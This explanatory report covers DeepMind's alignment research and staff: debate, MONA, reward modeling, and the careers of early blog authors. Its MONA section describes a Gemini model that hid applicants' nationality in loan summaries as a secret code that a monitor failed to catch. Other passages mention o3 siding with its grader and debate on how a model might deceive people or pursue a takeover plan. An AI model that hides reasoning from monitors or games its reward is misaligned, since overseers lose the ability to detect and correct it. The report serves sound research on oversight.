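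Later research has examined when debate might fail. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had worked on Kenton's study, and colleagues analyzed whether debate remains reliable against obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to locate. Another group studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the ability gap between the AI and its overseer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) covers both projects. Consultancy is also more than a baseline, since according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

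### MONA

Debate is an attempt to make bad behavior easier to detect. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), by Sebastian Farquhar, Varma, Shah and others, is meant to prevent multi-step exploits that the overseer still can't detect.

At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

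reward now + overseer's approval

Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer estimates how useful that action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. The training algorithm adds this approval to any immediate reward and reinforces the action accordingly.
4. It repeats this for the next action, and never passes later rewards back to earlier actions.

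The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. A model that followed the rules could therefore be right in only about 70% of cases, but one that secretly included nationality in the rewritten text could do much better.

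If a correct decision earns 1 point, an honest summary leads to about 0.7 points on average, and a summary with a hidden code leads to as much as 1. The monitor gives both summaries the same reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives the summary credit for the later decision, so it favors the code. Under MONA, the summary earns only the monitor's reward, so the model has no incentive to invent a code.

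The researchers trained models with each method five times. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models scored higher than they could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. In one example, the summary favorably described the finances of a Welsh teacher whose income was only slightly higher than her expenses. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary models but hardly affected the models trained with MONA, which scored about as well as the rules allowed.

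The experiment is good evidence that rewarding outcomes can produce hidden reasoning, but weaker evidence that penalties from a monitor cause it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used a hidden code. They suspected that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

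The overseer must also judge a plan by whether it looks sensible, not by how it turns out. In another version, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden code returned because it now earned approval.

Training with MONA will almost always produce lower measured reward than ordinary training, although in a programming experiment the MONA models did better on tests the researchers had held back. In the loan experiment, the model lost the extra accuracy that nationality would have provided, as the designers wanted. Elsewhere, MONA may sacrifice useful performance. An agent trained this way would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol, because human experts didn't see its value in advance. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits people could still mostly detect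 and fix.

### Shah's career and views

Shah began working on AI safety in 2017. In an older online biography, he describes his doctoral work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley on systems that learn to help a person without knowing at first what that person wants. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarized and commented on new research, and later joined DeepMind as a research scientist. He was leading ASAT by February 2025 and still led it in July 2026.

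His views on the risk are more moderate than many people's in his field. In his interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, he said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that no argument had convinced him it would happen by default. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for Google. According to Wiblin, most people working on AI safety expect AI systems to end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless a massive effort prevents it.

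Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith have argued that inaccurate feedback could accidentally train AI systems to deceive people. Shah agreed that this could easily happen and was perhaps even likely. But he expected developers to train models on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. A model would then learn to cheat for a high score over that period, which is very different from wanting to take over the world. He granted that short-term deception might generalize to long-term goals, and said he had no argument to rule this out. The July 2026 experiments on OpenAI's o3, in which later versions sided more with their grader, are consistent with his prediction that models would learn to cheat for a high score, but don't show whether a model would also deceive people in pursuit of longer-term plans.

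Shah also expected to see many of the problems coming and to have time to work on them. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest here, because a capable system might behave well until it had enough power to succeed at something worse. Shah accepted that safety methods would have to keep working past that point. He also didn't take much comfort from how well current models behave. He first became worried about systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and he didn't think current models were like that yet. His optimism therefore depends on the problems appearing in some form while people can still recover from mistakes.

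Shah thinks putting safety methods into practice at a company is harder than thinking of them. He told Wiblin that building a model means satisfying perhaps 100 constraints, and that a change that improves safety can unexpectedly upset several of the others. About two years earlier, in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters*, he said that managers must choose the right alignment methods and know how to apply them. However, a company's leaders must also want to use a method that requires them to give something up, which better engineering doesn't ensure.

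Wiblin pressed him on what outsiders should do if they don't trust those leaders. Shah opposed firm public commitments, partly because companies can drop them and partly because the best approach changes. A few years earlier, for example, some researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. Many now prefer to remove it, since it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or evade safeguards. Shah preferred that companies let in independent auditors who would publish their findings, though he wasn't sure this was politically feasible.

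## Where the authors of the early posts went

Sixteen people wrote four of the blog's early posts or the papers behind them. At least three of them, Jan Leike, Geoffrey Irving and Ramana Kumar, have since left DeepMind, and four were still there in 2025 or later. The posts are the 2018 opening post, the 2018 post on reward modeling, the 2020 post on specification gaming and a 2021 post on language agents. This section traces everyone on the bylines to avoid covering only the people whose departures made the news.

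Vika named Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini as the writers of the opening post, and DeepMind's copy of the 2020 post lists Krakovna and eight colleagues. For the other two posts, the table uses the papers' bylines. Six people wrote the reward modeling paper. Zac Kenton, Tom Everitt, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Irving wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They applied the blog's early concern with badly specified objectives to systems that act by producing text, where a designer's mistake could lead to deceptive or manipulative language.

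| Name | Early posts | Role at DeepMind | Next documented employer | Date of move | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedro Ortega | Opening | Researcher | Not documented | Not documented | DeepMind, 2018 |
| Vishal Maini | Opening, reward modeling | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | DeepMind, 2018 |
| Jan Leike | Reward modeling, specification gaming | Led the agent alignment team | OpenAI | Early 2021 | Anthropic, joined May 2024 |
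| David Krueger | Reward modeling | Intern | Not documented | Not documented | Mila and DeepMind, 2018 |
| Miljan Martic | Reward modeling | Researcher | Not documented | Not documented | DeepMind, 2018 |
| Shane Legg | Reward modeling, specification gaming | Co-founder | None documented | n/a | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
| Tom Everitt | Reward modeling, specification gaming, language agents | Research scientist | None documented | n/a | Google DeepMind, June 2025 |
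| Victoria Krakovna | Specification gaming | Research scientist | None documented | n/a | Google DeepMind, June 2026 |
| Jonathan Uesato | Specification gaming | Researcher | Not documented | Not documented | DeepMind, 2020 |
| Matthew Rahtz | Specification gaming | Researcher | Not documented | Not documented | DeepMind, 2020 |
| Ramana Kumar | Specification gaming | Researcher | Verifereum, his own project | By July 2024 | Foundation for Verified Software, 2026 |
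| Zac Kenton | Specification gaming, language agents | Researcher | None documented | n/a | Google DeepMind, April 2025 |
| Vladimir Mikulik | Specification gaming, language agents | Researcher | Not documented | Not documented | DeepMind, 2021 |
| Laura Weidinger | Language agents | Researcher | Not documented | Not documented | DeepMind, 2021 |
| Iason Gabriel | Language agents | Researcher | Not documented | Not documented | DeepMind, 2021 |
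| Geoffrey Irving | Language agents | Led the Scalable Alignment Team | UK AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Resolution, 2026 |

A person marked "Not documented" may have stayed or left, so the table can't give a departure rate. Krueger differs from the rest because he came to DeepMind as an intern from Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

Several of the sixteen had worked together before the blog existed. Leike, Martic, Ortega, Krakovna, Everitt, Legg and others built a set of small test environments for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). One environment tested whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent.

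### Jan Leike and reward modeling

Leike wrote his doctorate on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, and then moved to experimental work. By 2019 he was a senior research scientist at DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Reward modeling has two parts, learning a reward from human judgments and then training an agent to earn it. Leike, Martic and Legg had already tried this with Paul Christiano and others in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one. The reward model gave each clip a score and turned the scores into a prediction:

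chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. If people usually choose B instead, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Meanwhile the agent trains by reinforcement learning to produce behavior that the model scores highly.

Leike and colleagues described this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. A person needs to rate only some of the agent's behavior, because the reward model rates the rest. The learning algorithm works out which of the agent's earlier actions led to a good result, so the person doesn't have to. When an agent misbehaves, researchers can check whether the reward model scored the behavior wrongly or the agent failed to learn the behavior that the model scores highly.

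One of the method's two assumptions is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues offered a short argument that a suitable reward function at least exists. This function rewards the agent only if its history is one of the possible histories in which it behaves as it should. As long as at least one such history exists, an agent that earns the maximum reward behaves well. But nobody can write down the full set of these histories, so the argument doesn't show that human feedback will lead a model to this function or to one close enough.

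The other assumption is that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admitted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They expected the assumption to hold if the user also asked for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

In the comments on the announcement by Vika, Leike explained how the recursive version would work. One agent proposes a plan, a second agent points out the plan's biggest weakness, and a person decides whether the weakness is serious. If x is the plan, y is the criticism, and φ(x, y) means that the plan survives the criticism, the first agent is looking for a plan for which

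∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In words, there is a plan that survives every criticism. The person only has to judge one criticism at a time.

A reader, Wei Dai, asked whether this was new, since Christiano had already proposed something very similar. Christiano replied that it fit within his framework, iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistance to train successively stronger systems. As he understood it, the DeepMind researchers had arrived at their proposal mostly independently.

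Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind, as Filan (2023) recounted in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. At OpenAI, he co-wrote *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which applied the same two steps to GPT-3. The researchers trained a reward model on people's rankings of the model's answers, then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

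By July 2023 Leike was co-leading OpenAI's new superalignment team, which had given itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability to help. This plan is close to the recursive proposal of 2018 and has the same weakness, because someone still has to judge whether the automated researcher's work is good.

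Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after that interview. According to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. His criticism was about OpenAI and doesn't explain why he left DeepMind three years earlier.

He joined Anthropic later that month to continue working on alignment. His current title there is uncertain. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) called Evan Hubinger the company's alignment science lead in September 2026.

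### Geoffrey Irving, from debate to Resolution

Irving worked at Google Brain and led a team at OpenAI before he came to DeepMind. His Scalable Alignment Team tried to make AI systems do what people want even when people find it hard to tell what that is. DeepMind set out the team's plan in the 2022 recruitment post:

- Help people supervise capable systems, for instance by having the systems criticize their own answers.
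- Make sure a system's explanations match its actual reasoning.
- Have testers search for failures that don't occur in normal use.

The researchers thought none of these would be enough alone. A system that helps its judge might invent a good reason for a decision it made for other reasons. A faithful explanation might take up terabytes, too long for anyone to read. Even with both, people would miss rare failures. The team also recruited cognitive scientists, since the plan depended on how well people judge arguments.

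Debate, which Irving had proposed with colleagues in 2018, was the team's main example of the first approach. It extends the exchange of plan and criticism that Leike described by letting each side reply to the other again. In an online comment from his time at DeepMind, Irving compared such methods using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. He modeled the human judge as an algorithm limited to a feasible (polynomial) amount of time. With two ideal debaters, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone.

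The result assumes that the debaters find the best possible arguments. In 2026, Irving told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that experiments at OpenAI had shown why this matters. Irving had hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

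This is also a serious problem for reward modeling. Leike and colleagues had relied on explanations being easier to check than to produce, but even a well-informed opponent couldn't check this one. Irving said that researchers still had no good solution.

His time at DeepMind also made him doubt that good behavior in familiar situations will carry over to new ones. He recalled that Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022, had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write horribly racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models generalize better. Irving partly agreed but thought AI companies were relying on this too much.

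In 2024 Irving joined the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, and became its chief scientist. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave the need for coordination as a reason for taking his first government job and described that work as under-resourced. The institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million research program.

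In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving to start a nonprofit. He and his co-founders launched it as Sequent but renamed it Resolution about two weeks later. He explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a startup founded by a friend and former colleague was already using the name Sequent. Irving is Resolution's chief scientist. The other founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn.

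Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders of Resolution want good reasons to expect that it will be safe. They argue that AI companies mostly react to problems as they appear, using methods that work now but may stop working at a point no one can predict. Resolution plans to combine experiments with mathematical proofs, for example a proof that a method such as debate would make unsafe behavior acceptably rare, given enough training and data. It also plans to automate much of this research.

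The founders know of no single approach with a high chance of success, so they are pursuing several at once. Their proofs will rest on assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy, and the founders aren't confident that automated research will arrive in time.

They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to its models. They stayed independent partly because they might find only evidence that alignment is hard, and they expected that speaking up about it would be easier from outside. They also thought safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

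Resolution reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its first funder took six weeks to go from an initial conversation to a confirmed grant. The funder committed $108 million and will add $52 million depending on hiring and how much computing power Resolution needs. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Irving rejects his former colleague Shah's argument that training a model on tasks of a month or less is unlikely to teach it to pursue a takeover. Irving told Reed that this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model might spend a week drawing up a three-year plan in which every step also takes about a week. Skills learned on week-long tasks could then be enough to carry out the whole plan.

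Irving's reply is convincing about what a model could do, but Shah's argument is also about motivation. A model able to carry out a three-year plan still needs a reason to start one. Irving answered this point more tentatively: he saw no strong argument that a model which already cheats in small ways would behave better once it could do something much worse.

### Later departures and the alumni statement

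Scott Emmons, who wrote for the blog in July 2025, had left Google DeepMind by that December. He trained at the same Berkeley center as Shah and co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. In his MATS profile, Emmons calls himself independent and lists Google DeepMind as his most recent employer. The results he lists include evidence for monitoring a model's written reasoning, a practice that had become central to ASAT's work by 2026.

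All the dated departures came before Google changed DeepMind's leadership in August 2026, so that change can't explain them. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced that Hassabis would hand day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* cited delayed models and the loss of several top researchers as background. Some employees had also said publicly that they resigned over a deal allowing the Pentagon to use Google's technology. Google did not attribute the change to model delays, and Pichai and Hassabis did not mention ASAT in their messages to staff.

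A month earlier, Farquhar and Shah had written that many of ASAT's "alumni" were working full-time on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK institute and elsewhere, as well as at Google DeepMind. Only two of the sixteen early authors are known to have joined the three outside organizations they named. Leike went to OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Irving went to the UK institute. Kumar went into software verification instead. Two people are too few to count as "many", but nine of the sixteen careers are undocumented, so we can't tell from the table whether the statement is true.

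It may also be the wrong group to test. Farquhar and Shah made the remark while describing how team members advise outside researchers, so by "alumni" they probably meant people the team had advised rather than former employees. The team had supervised roughly 50 researchers in a single year, so "many" is plausible, but Farquhar and Shah gave no names or numbers.
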